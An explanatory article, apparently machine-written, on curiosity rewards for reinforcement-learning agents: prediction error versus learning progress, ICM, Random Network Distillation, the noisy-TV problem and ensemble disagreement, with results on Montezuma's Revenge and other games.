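# Curiosity rewards in artificial agents: prediction error, learning progress and how they compare with human curiosity

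## What it means to reward an agent for curiosity

A curiosity reward is a number that a learning program, called an "agent", computes from its own observations and learning and then tries to maximise. Engineers use such rewards to get agents to explore. An agent might control a robot or play a video game, and it ordinarily learns by trial and error from rewards that the task supplies for things like scoring points or reaching a goal. A curiosity reward is added to the task's reward or replaces it. Depending on the design, it rises when the agent meets something unfamiliar, when its predictions fail, or when its predictions improve. Agents that maximise these different rewards can behave very differently.

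### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state (what its sensors register and what it remembers), takes an action, and receives a reward, a single number. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for an agent that never stops.

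Random exploration works in this scheme as long as rewards are common. Suppose instead that the only reward in a building lies beyond twenty junctions, and only one of the four exits at each junction is right. An agent that picks exits at random has about a one in a trillion (1 in 4²⁰) chance of reaching the reward on a given attempt. Until it does, every attempt returns zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another. Faster computers help little, because each further junction multiplies the expected number of attempts by four.

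An intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself, gives it something to learn from in the meantime. The usual recipe adds it to the extrinsic reward, the one that comes from the task or environment:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

The weight β sets how much the curiosity reward counts relative to the task reward, r_ext. If β is too small, the agent wanders at random, and if it is too large, the agent neglects the task. Where there is no task, r_ext is zero and the agent learns from the curiosity reward alone. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, added the two rewards without a weight, which is equivalent to β = 1. The algorithm that adjusts the policy needs no change, since it receives only the total. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, explain more generally that once a designer has expressed motives such as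 food, mating or novelty as numbers, the agent can compare them and trade one against another.

The intrinsic reward, r_int, depends on what the agent has already learned, so the same action in the same place can earn a large reward early on and none later. The reward for reaching a goal, by contrast, is the same on the thousandth visit as on the first. Designers usually want the intrinsic reward to fade, because the agent then comes closer to maximising the task's own reward. If it does not fade, the agent continues to have an incentive to do something other than the task.

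Psychologists use "intrinsic" somewhat differently. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence. Oudeyer and colleagues, who quote this definition, note that definitions like it can become circular. The engineering sense is narrower and easier to check because it depends only on where the reward comes from.

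### Two puzzles and a television

Most curiosity rewards need a world model, the part of the agent that predicts its next observation from what it sees and does. The prediction error is the distance between that prediction and what the agent then observes. Whether a large error is a good reason to reward the agent depends on what caused it.

For example, an agent might be in a room with three objects. The first is a puzzle box with buttons and lights, and the agent has already learned which lights go on and off when it presses each button. The second is a similar box whose lights follow a fixed rule that the agent has not yet learned. The third is a television showing static, where each dot is black or white with equal probability, whatever the agent does. For each light or dot, the agent's world model predicts a number between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The prediction error is the squared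 difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over the lights or dots.

At the solved box, the error is 0. At the new box, an untrained model's best guess is 0.5 everywhere, which gives an error of 0.25, and the error falls towards 0 with training. At the television, the best guess is also 0.5, but the error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains.

The new box and the television static therefore produce the same prediction error at first, but for different reasons. The error on the box comes from reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data can remove. The error on the static comes from unlearnable noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness the agent can't predict however much data it has. The agent can't distinguish the two from a single measurement of the error, so it has to track how the error changes with practice or estimate its own epistemic uncertainty.

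Oudeyer and colleagues illustrate the same three cases with an infant. She can try to predict the walls (too easy), how her hand will move across her field of view when she moves her arm (hard at first but learnable), or the colour of the next car to pass the window (new each time and not learnable). Whether something is learnable also depends on the observer, since somebody with a view up the street could predict the car's colour. Similarly, a puzzle may follow a fixed rule that is too complicated for a particular world model, and for that model, at that stage, the puzzle is much like static.

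Four candidate rewards appear again and again in the literature, and they sort the three objects differently.

Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met a state, whether or not there is anything to learn there. In the simplest form that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, the agent counts its visits to each state and receives a reward inversely proportional to the count. The solved box then gives almost no reward, because the agent has seen all its patterns many times. The new box gives reward for a while. The static can give reward indefinitely, because even a screen of a hundred dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so practically every picture is a first visit. That result depends on what the designer counts as a state. If "standing in front of the television" is one state, whatever the screen shows, its novelty wears off as fast as that of anything else in the room.

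An agent whose reward is the prediction error itself also ends up watching the static. It ignores the solved box and explores the new one, but its reward there falls as its predictions improve, while the television continues to give a reward of 0.25 per step. This is the noisy-TV problem, in which a source of unlearnable noise holds a curious agent's attention. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a related reward, based on surprise, that avoids the problem in this case. The model also estimates how uncertain its own predictions are, and the agent is rewarded only when the error is higher than expected. Once the model has learned to expect an error of 0.25 from the television, an error of that size earns no reward.

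Learning progress is the rate at which the error falls with practice, and rewarding it favours the new box. The solved box gives no reward because its error is already zero. The static gives none because its error cannot fall, except briefly at the start if the model begins with confident guesses of 0 or 1. Those guesses are wrong for about half the dots, giving an error of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 as the model learns to guess 0.5 instead. The new box gives a reward for as long as the agent is getting better at predicting it. All this assumes that the agent can measure the fall in error accurately, which is much harder than measuring the error itself.

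Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, using the divergence between its beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before. Suppose the agent considers eight rules for the new box equally likely, and one press of a button eliminates four of them. It has gained one bit, and two more equally informative presses would identify the rule. The agent gains no information from the solved box because it already knows the rule. It can learn from the static that black and white are equally common, but after a few thousand dots that belief hardly changes. Rewarding information gain therefore favours the new box too, provided the agent considers the hypothesis that the dots are random. If it considers only fixed rules, each new picture contradicts its latest hypothesis, and its beliefs may keep changing without becoming more accurate.

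### From Berlyne to Schmidhuber

Before researchers built curiosity into artificial agents, psychologists tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger. Oudeyer and colleagues recount that in the 1950s Harry Harlow proposed a drive to manipulate, and Montgomery a drive to explore. Robert White objected in 1959 that hunger is a response to a deficit in the body, which eating repairs, while exploring does not seem to repair anything.

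Daniel Berlyne asked which properties of a stimulus attract exploration. His list in a 1965 text included novelty, change, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity. He called these properties "collative" because each depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what a person expects and what she perceives. He held that information theory could describe them all, which made his account attractive to people who wanted to express curiosity as a formula. He had also suggested, in 1960, that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new.

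Berlyne specified that he meant subjective uncertainty, which depends on a person's own probabilities. But a newcomer is equally unsure about the new box and the static, so subjective uncertainty does not distinguish between them. Oudeyer and colleagues make much the same objection to using novelty and complexity to guide exploration. Many things are novel and complex, but few contain a pattern that anyone could learn, and seeking a moderate amount of novelty does not guarantee finding one.

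In 1990, Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error. His NIPS conference paper *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes two neural networks that learn side by side. A controller chooses actions, and a model network predicts their consequences, including signals for pain and pleasure. The two can get stuck if the controller keeps repeating an action that looks best according to a faulty model, because it then never produces the experience that would correct the model. One remedy he offered was to make the controller's outputs partly random, with the amount of randomness also learned. The other, which he called adaptive curiosity and boredom, was to "spend additional reinforcement whenever there is a mismatch" between what the model expects and what happens. He credited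 this principle to his own technical report of the same year. The paper describes it in a single sentence, and the experiments, on a flip-flop and on balancing a pole, test other parts of the method.

*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) followed with a fuller design that also rewards error. According to Schmidhuber's summary in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, part of the model network learned to predict how large the model's error would be, and the controller's goal was to increase that predicted error. Boredom needed no separate mechanism because, as the model improved in one part of the world, the reward there disappeared and the controller moved on.

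*Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, also from 1991, switches to rewarding improvement in the model. In it, Schmidhuber raises two objections to his earlier scheme. First, in an environment with some randomness, the controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and collect reward there, even though the model cannot be expected to get any better. Second, some parts of the world are learnable but hard, and a sensible learner would start with the easy parts, which requires estimating how difficult each part will be. To address both objections, the system needs to learn something about the effects of further learning.

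His solution adds a confidence module, whose job in the simplest version is to estimate how wrong the world model will be in a given situation. After each step the agent updates the world model and the confidence module, and the intrinsic reward is the estimate before the update minus the estimate after it. If the module expected an error of 0.20 and now expects 0.18, the agent earns 0.02. If the estimate goes up, the reward is negative. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these changes, so a situation that will teach it something only several steps from now can still attract it. (He also sketched a variant that rewards the absolute size of the change the model expects in its own outputs.)

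The citation "Schmidhuber, 1991" is ambiguous because two papers dated 1991 propose opposite rewards. Oudeyer and colleagues, for example, cite it for prediction error on one page and for learning progress on another. Schmidhuber (2010) dates his reward for errors to 1990, his reward for expected improvement to 1991, and his reward for information gain, the relative entropy between beliefs before and after an observation, to 1995. He later generalised improvement into compression progress, a reward for finding shorter descriptions of past observations.

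In his 1991 paper on rewarding improvement, Schmidhuber reports a test in which an agent moved about a two-dimensional world of 100 states while its world model learned to predict the world's reactions, which were partly random and partly deterministic. He scored the model only on the deterministic reactions, which is fair because the random ones could not be predicted. With the curiosity reward, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon found the states where there was something to learn and concentrated on them. The paper compares this agent only with random search, not with an agent rewarded for prediction error. The experiment therefore supports directed exploration over undirected exploration, but the paper's only support for rewarding improvement rather than error is the argument from randomness.

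## Rewarding the agent for its prediction errors

In 1991 Schmidhuber switched from rewarding prediction error to rewarding improvement, but engineers who trained agents on images in the 2010s often went back to rewarding error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they kept error as the reward and changed what the agent has to predict.

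### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

If an agent has to predict every pixel of its next image, leaves moving in a breeze would hold its attention much as television static does, even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues, who give this example, divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves. They argue that a good curiosity reward should respond to the first two kinds and ignore the third.

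Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to do this with three neural networks. At each step:

1. An encoder, φ, turns the observation before the action, s_t, and the observation after it, s_{t+1}, into two short lists of numbers. In the experiments each list had 288 numbers and summarised four small greyscale images, or 7,056 pixels.
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the inverse model and the encoder together to improve the guess.
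3. A forward model receives the first list and the action, and predicts the second list.
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one:

r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Here φ̂(s_{t+1}) is the forward model's prediction and η is a scaling factor. If the lists had only two numbers each, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and an outcome of (0.6, 0.6) would give a squared distance of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With η = 1, the reward would then be 0.125.

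The inverse model filters out details like the position of a leaf, which doesn't help it work out whether the agent stepped left or right. Training therefore doesn't push the encoder to represent leaves, and the forward model can't make errors about something its target leaves out. An encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's error could turn every image into the same list, making the error zero everywhere. The inverse model prevents this because it couldn't infer the action from identical lists. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which adapts the design, points out that in ICM only the inverse model's errors change the encoder. Its own encoder learns from both models' errors and relies on the inverse task to keep the lists from becoming identical.

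Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a 3D environment built from the shooter *Doom*. The agent's only task reward came from finding a vest in a map of nine rooms. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learning algorithm without curiosity failed, while ICM and a version that predicted raw pixels both succeeded. From 350 steps away, only ICM succeeded, in two of its three runs. The researchers then returned the agent to the 270-step start and replaced 40% of the image with white noise. ICM still reached a perfect score, while the pixel version did much worse than before.

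The filter is less good at keeping things that can affect the agent, such as the other vehicle. Pathak and colleagues want the encoding to include them, but the inverse model is trained only to identify the agent's action, so the encoding can leave out anything that doesn't help with that. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) gives a recent example. Its agent, Wayfarer, does not seek prediction errors, but it trains an encoder on a similar inverse task and derives its intrinsic rewards from features that change slowly. In *Freeway*, a game about crossing a road, the slowest feature tracked two slow cars when the encoder was trained without the inverse task, and only the player's own position when the task was included. This removed a distraction, but the player also has to avoid the cars. Wayfarer chooses its actions with a separate network that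 still receives the whole image. ICM's policy also has its own encoder, so an ICM agent can still see the cars, though it may earn little reward for finding them unpredictable. The filter also doesn't remove noise that the agent can set off itself, such as a television with a remote control.

### Curiosity without a task

A year later, an overlapping team kept ICM's basic scheme, which rewards the agent for its forward model's errors, but removed the task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which curious agents controlled both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. They recorded the game scores but never used them for training.

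They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, losing the last life takes the agent back to the opening screen. The agent has seen that screen many times and predicts it well, so it gets little reward there and still learns to avoid dying.

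The team compared four ways of encoding the image for the forward model: raw pixels, the features of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images), ICM's inverse-model features, and the features of an untrained network with random weights. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The researchers suggest that random features worked so well because the network never changes, which gives the forward model a fixed target, and because Atari images are simple enough for random features to preserve most of what matters. Learned features seemed to transfer better. After training on one daytime level of *Super Mario Bros.*, only the agent with inverse-model features benefited from this on a level with night-time colours.

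Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than it. The results were more impressive in *Super Mario Bros.*, where an agent playing 2,048 copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, all without any reward from the game.

According to Burda and colleagues, scores rise in *Breakout* because hitting bricks earns points and also leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. More generally, they suggest that game designers arrange their games as a curriculum, in which playing well leads to new things. In *Pong*, however, seeking novelty did not keep raising the score. The games got longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies went on for so long that the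 emulator failed and started cycling through random colours.

Ponnock and Ho (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, provide some direct evidence for the curriculum. They rebuilt the game's first level and compared its original order with random permutations. Agents learned fastest with the original order, and it was the only one without catastrophic failures. These agents learned from task rewards, however, so the experiment supports the claim that the level's order helps agents learn, but not the further claim that curiosity makes an agent follow the curriculum. Either way, curiosity succeeded in the 2018 study partly because people designed the games to make players want to see what comes next, and there is no reason to expect a warehouse or a power grid to have that property.

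### Random Network Distillation

The large-scale study used a random network to encode the forward model's target. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the forward model and kept the random network. They began by listing four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The model has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information, or is too simple to express the answer.
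- The training procedure fails to find the best available model.

Only the lack of examples is a good reason to explore. Random Network Distillation (RND) is meant to filter out randomness and the model's own limitations by setting a prediction problem that has neither. It uses two networks, and both receive the new observation. The target network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns the image into a list of numbers. The predictor, f̂, learns to produce the same list. The reward is the mismatch:

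r_int = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The target's output is meaningless but not random, since the same image always produces the same output. The designers choose the target, so they can also make sure that the predictor is capable of imitating it. The method relies on neural networks usually predicting better on inputs that resemble their training data. If the agent has often seen a room, the predictor has trained on many similar images, so the mismatch between its output and the target's is small.

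A sufficiently good predictor might learn to imitate the target on every image, including those it has never seen, and new places would then earn no reward. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit. They varied the share of the other digit and measured the mismatch between predictor and target on new examples of it. The mismatch fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so ordinary training did not generalise well enough to eliminate the error on rare digits.

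RND measures novelty more than surprise, because the predictor never receives the previous observation or the action. If a lift stops at random at one of two floors, a forward model can't predict which floor will appear, so its error stays high, but RND gives almost no reward once both floors are familiar. When a mileage counter turns from 4,999 to 5,000 for the first time, a forward model that has learned to count predicts the new display, so there is no surprise, but RND can still give a reward because the agent has never seen that display. *HAC Explore* (2021) describes RND as a simple way to measure how often an agent has visited a state. Static is therefore still a problem for RND, because it keeps producing new pictures.

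### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

RND became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids skulls and other traps in an underground maze. The first level has 24 rooms. According to Lintunen and Machado, getting the first key takes about 70 correct decisions. Early deep-learning agents that did well on other Atari games often never left the first room.

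Burda and colleagues trained their agents for about two billion frames. The emulator randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, so an agent could not rely on memorising a sequence of moves. The RND agent reached a mean score of 8,152, against 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a curiosity reward. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. With no task reward, RND agents still consistently found more than half of the rooms.

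The most informative comparison changed only the prediction problem, replacing RND's predictor with a forward model that received the current observation and the action and predicted the random features of the next observation. The mean score fell to 400. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the randomly repeated actions made it impossible to know which side of the boundary it would be on after the next step, and the resulting prediction errors kept rewarding it.

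The score of 8,152 reflects more than the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several exploration bonuses to one common agent and trained it for 200 million frames. Pseudo-counts, an older method that estimates how often the agent has met similar states, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer bonuses. The benchmark tested RND's bonus with about a tenth as many frames as the original experiments and without the original paper's other techniques, which had been critical to its result.

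Current results on the game depend on whether the algorithm may save its position and return to it. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, allow this and report a mean score of 196,312. Their method runs a population of simulated players that act mostly at random. When a player dies, it restarts from the saved position of the surviving player with the highest score, with ties broken by the largest RND error. A second stage then trains a policy by starting it near the end of a successful game and gradually moving the starting point back. The search failed without RND's error as a measure of uncertainty, but no agent learns to maximise that error. Saved positions are impractical on a physical robot, and the researchers also programmed the search to treat a lost life as a dead end.

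The game is still hard without saved positions. In Lintunen and Machado's comparison at 200 million frames, Wayfarer averaged 4,187, a little below the human reference score, while two standard agents, Rainbow and IQN, averaged close to zero. The table gives mean scores, but the conditions differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Method | Mean score | Saved positions? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
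| Average human player | 4,753 | no | Burda and colleagues |
| PPO without curiosity | 2,497 | no | Burda and colleagues |
| Forward-model error | 400 | no | Burda and colleagues |
| RND | 8,152 | no | Burda and colleagues |
| DreamerV3, which learns partly from imagined experience | 1,829 | no | Lintunen and Machado |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | no | Lintunen and Machado |
| Go-Explore, an earlier search method | 43,791 | yes | Mhammedi and Cohan |
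| Search guided by RND error | 196,312 | yes | Mhammedi and Cohan |

Knowing what to do in the game is not enough either. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), the language model GPT-4o recognized that it had to fetch the key but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

### Fading, scale and weight

The curiosity reward is meant to fade as the predictor learns, but it can fade before the policy has learned how to reach a new room. Burda and colleagues wanted to train the policy on more parallel games without making the reward fade faster, so with 128 games they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that training on a changing reward is wasteful because the agent has to keep relearning its policy.

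An agent rewarded only for its prediction errors can get worse once its surroundings become predictable. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* from curiosity alone. When they tried the same policy on the third level, it covered a mean distance of 319, but after further curiosity-only training there, the distance fell to 98. The agent kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. A task reward can preserve useful behaviour in such cases. Curiosity also can't help an agent over an obstacle if it never sees the other side. On the first level, the agent got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, because it had never received a reward for what lay beyond.

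Prediction errors also have no natural unit. An error of 5 might be large for one encoder and negligible for another, and typical errors shrink during training. Burda and colleagues divide RND's reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the summed curiosity rewards. They also rescale the images before passing them to the target network, because its weights are frozen and it might otherwise give nearly the same output for every image. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, instead use roughly log(1 + e/ē) for the prediction-error part of their reward, where e is the current error and ē its running mean. An error of average size then gives about 0.69, and one ten times the average gives about 2.4, whatever the unit. But this kind of scaling also counteracts the decline in reward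 as the agent learns. If every error halves, the running mean eventually halves too, and the reward returns to its old level, so it reflects only how errors differ between situations.

That makes the weight β more important. RND weighted the task reward twice as heavily as the normalised curiosity reward, so β was effectively 0.5. In a side experiment of the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used 0.01 without tuning. Scores improved in four of five games with sparse rewards, but in *Private Eye* the mean fell from about 5,020 to 3,037. With three runs per game, that drop could be due to chance.

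If the weight β on the curiosity reward is too large, it can turn an agent away from its task. Suppose a goal worth 1 is a hundred steps away and ends the game, while a nearby skull moves in ways that keep earning the agent a curiosity reward of 0.02 per step. With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 0.37 now, and staying with the skull forever is worth 0.02β/(1 − 0.99) = 2β. The agent therefore does better by ignoring the goal if β is above about 0.18. Burda and colleagues saw something similar, which they called "dancing with skulls". Once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that these moments stay novel because they are hard to bring about, so the agent has seen relatively few of them.

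The two rewards also need different handling when the agent dies. If "game over" cancels all future curiosity reward, the agent becomes too cautious to try a dangerous jump towards an unexplored room. If "game over" doesn't cancel future task reward, the agent can collect easy points near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Burda and colleagues therefore had the agent estimate the two sums of future reward separately, let only the curiosity sum continue past the end of a game, and added the estimates. The agents found more rooms this way, though their average scores were about the same.

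RND also had trouble when exploring further meant giving up points now. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors but only four keys, and the player has to open the two final doors to finish it. Opening a door uses up a key and earns points immediately, so the player must leave two easier doors shut and forgo their points. The curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent rarely stumbled on the solution. A larger β would make the points matter less but also make the skulls more attractive.

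## How random inputs capture an agent that seeks prediction error

Television static is a more serious distraction than a skull that patrols a fixed path, because the agent's model can learn to predict the skull's movements but can never learn to predict the static.

### Why the reward never runs out

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the noisy-TV problem by splitting the agent's next observation into two parts:

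o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

Here s′ is the state of the world after action a, g(s′, a) is the part of the observation that follows from the state and the action, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the world works. If the noise averages out to zero and the agent's model predicts ô, the expected squared error is

E‖o′ − ô‖² = ‖g(s′, a) − ô‖² + Var(ε)

where Var(ε) adds up the variance of the noise over all the numbers in the observation. Training can bring ‖g(s′, a) − ô‖² down to zero but has no effect on Var(ε), so the expected error never falls below the variance of the noise.

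*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) calculates this floor for a test world of 30 × 30 cells, half of which produce 200 new random bits on every visit. The best prediction for each bit is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the distance between prediction and outcome is √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07 however long the model trains. The mean squared error is 0.25, the same as for the television static earlier.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns a reward of 0.25 on every step it watches the television. If it watches forever, its total discounted reward is 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. If the error on a new puzzle box also starts at 0.25 but halves every ten steps as the model learns, the total for the box is only about 3.3. An agent that estimates both totals correctly will go straight to the television and stay there.

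Some agents receive as their reward the negative logarithm of the probability that their model gave to the outcome, instead of the squared error. Burda and colleagues point out that, even with a perfect model, the expected reward then equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent seeks the transitions with the highest entropy. A screen with 200 random dots earns it 200 times as much reward as a coin toss. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) observed the same preference when they let an agent choose among four groups of images with increasingly random labels. The agent favoured the noisiest groups when they rewarded it for prediction error.

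Errors can stay high for reasons other than noise. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard result from statistics to divide the expected error into noise, bias and variance. Variance is how much the prediction would differ if the model had trained on a different sample of experience, and it shrinks as the model gains experience. Bias is the error that would remain on average, for example because the model is too simple. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error.

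### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues didn't notice random inputs capturing the agent in any of the games in their large-scale study, so they set up the problem deliberately in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received +1 for reaching the goal. Without a curiosity reward, the agent never found the goal, but with one it typically learned to reach it every time.

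The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, both for agents that predicted random features and for agents that predicted ICM's inverse-model features. With enough training, some agents still reached the goal consistently, though these agents also had a task reward to draw them away from the screen.

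ICM's encoder can leave out a television that changes channel by itself. But once the agent has the remote control, a new picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so training the inverse model tends to make the encoder represent the screen. The encoder could in principle record only that the picture changed, not what it shows, but the training doesn't require this.

Ordinary games can contain the same trap. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found one in *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car around a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks move to random places, and the dynamite goes off at unpredictable times. An agent that used inverse-model features and had no task reward kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. It got a high score this way because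 a bank occasionally reappeared right on top of the car. Studies of curiosity often use game scores to measure exploration, but here the share of the maze that the agent covered fell sharply as its score rose.

### Where the randomness comes from

Some noise is there whatever the agent does, like a flickering screen on a wall, and the agent can avoid it only by looking elsewhere. Other noise appears when the agent acts, such as when it presses a button on a remote control or tosses a coin. Noise that the agent can trigger is usually worse for an agent that seeks prediction error, because it can get the reward at every step, wherever it is.

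The world's dynamics can also be random. A pedestrian may turn left or right, or a robot's wheels may slip so that the same command moves it a different distance each time. In the formula above, this randomness is in s′, not ε. Even when ε is zero and the new state fully determines the observation, the agent can't know that state in advance, so its prediction error has a floor above zero.

Burda and colleagues note that a partial view of the world has the same effect, even if nothing in the world is random. For example, an agent might be in either of two identical corridors, with a kitchen behind it in one and an office behind it in the other. A model that receives only the current image can't tell which room will appear when the agent turns round, so it predicts a blend of the two and is wrong every time. A model that remembers how the agent got to the corridor can predict the room, but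 not where the furniture is if somebody has moved it in the meantime.

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of randomness in one small maze. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, had no task reward, and had to get past four blocks. They tested RND and BYOL-Explore. BYOL-Explore remembers its history and receives a reward for errors in predicting its own learned summaries of future images.

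| Source of randomness | BYOL-Explore (prediction error) | RND |
|---|---|---|
| None | passed all four blocks | passed all four, then lost interest |
| Blocks move at random | got little further than the second block | explored the whole maze |
| Random pixels cover a quarter of the frames | did worse than with moving blocks | did worse than with moving blocks |
| Random pixels appear whenever the agent does nothing | got stuck immediately | did very badly |

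In the last condition, BYOL-Explore repeatedly chose to do nothing, because doing nothing produced the noise. RND coped with the moving blocks because they have only a limited number of positions. Each condition had only three runs, but the differences were large.

### Controllable features

To reduce the effect of random inputs, ICM measures prediction error on features from an inverse model, which requires one additional network. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an implementation in which the inverse model has 2.21 million parameters and the forward model 2.65 million. Mavor-Parker and colleagues confirmed that ICM is vulnerable to noise that the agent can switch on. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, they added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and the noise attracted both agents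 that used ICM's features and agents that used RND.

Slipping wheels should also defeat the filter. An inverse model can't infer the agent's actions without its position, so the encoder keeps the position, and a random slip then causes an error in predicting it.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, try to measure the variance directly. They train k forward models and reward the agent for going where the models' predictions differ:

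r_int = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here fᵢ(x, a) is model i's prediction for observation x and action a, and f̄ is the average of all k predictions. The researchers used five models and gave each one different random starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience to train on.

Suppose the five models predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the brightness of a light on the new puzzle box. Their average is 0.5, and the reward is 0.076. Once all five have learned the rule, they make the same prediction and the reward is zero. At the television, they also end up making the same prediction, 0.5 for every dot, so the reward disappears even though the error stays at 0.25.

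The reward should also fade for things that are predictable in principle but too hard for the models. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' motion isn't inherently random, but predicting how each one will fall is so difficult that an error-seeking agent could play with them indefinitely. Five models with the same limitations can converge on the same average prediction, and the agent then moves on, even if a larger model could have learned to predict the keys.

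In a simple test with handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, while the reward from disagreement fell to almost zero for both. The agent that seeks disagreement also did better than an error-seeking agent in the maze with the television and remote control, and about as well in the maze without them. It outperformed earlier methods in Atari games where the emulator repeated the previous action half the time, though it started more slowly in *Pong*.

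Another advantage of disagreement is that the agent can calculate it before acting, because the formula doesn't contain the outcome. The researchers used this to adjust a robot arm's policy directly, without trial-and-error reinforcement learning. The arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, against 17% for random movements and 1% for a policy that learned from prediction error by reinforcement learning. The disagreement and prediction-error policies differed in both reward and learning method, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from disagreement.

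The main drawback is that the agent needs several models. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the ensemble has 26.47 million parameters, about ten times as many as the single forward model. Jarrett and colleagues add that large ensembles are hard to train and that their members often converge on the same outputs too early. The reward then disappears before the agent has learned anything, and the agent has no incentive to go back.

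### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs. For each pixel, it predicts a value, ŝ, and how far off that value is likely to be, expressed as a variance, σ̂². The reward is the error minus the predicted variance, averaged over the D pixels:

r_int = (1/D) Σⱼ [(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − η·σ̂ⱼ²]

The weight η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. The resulting reward resembles the surprise reward that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, which the agent receives only when the error is larger than the model predicted.

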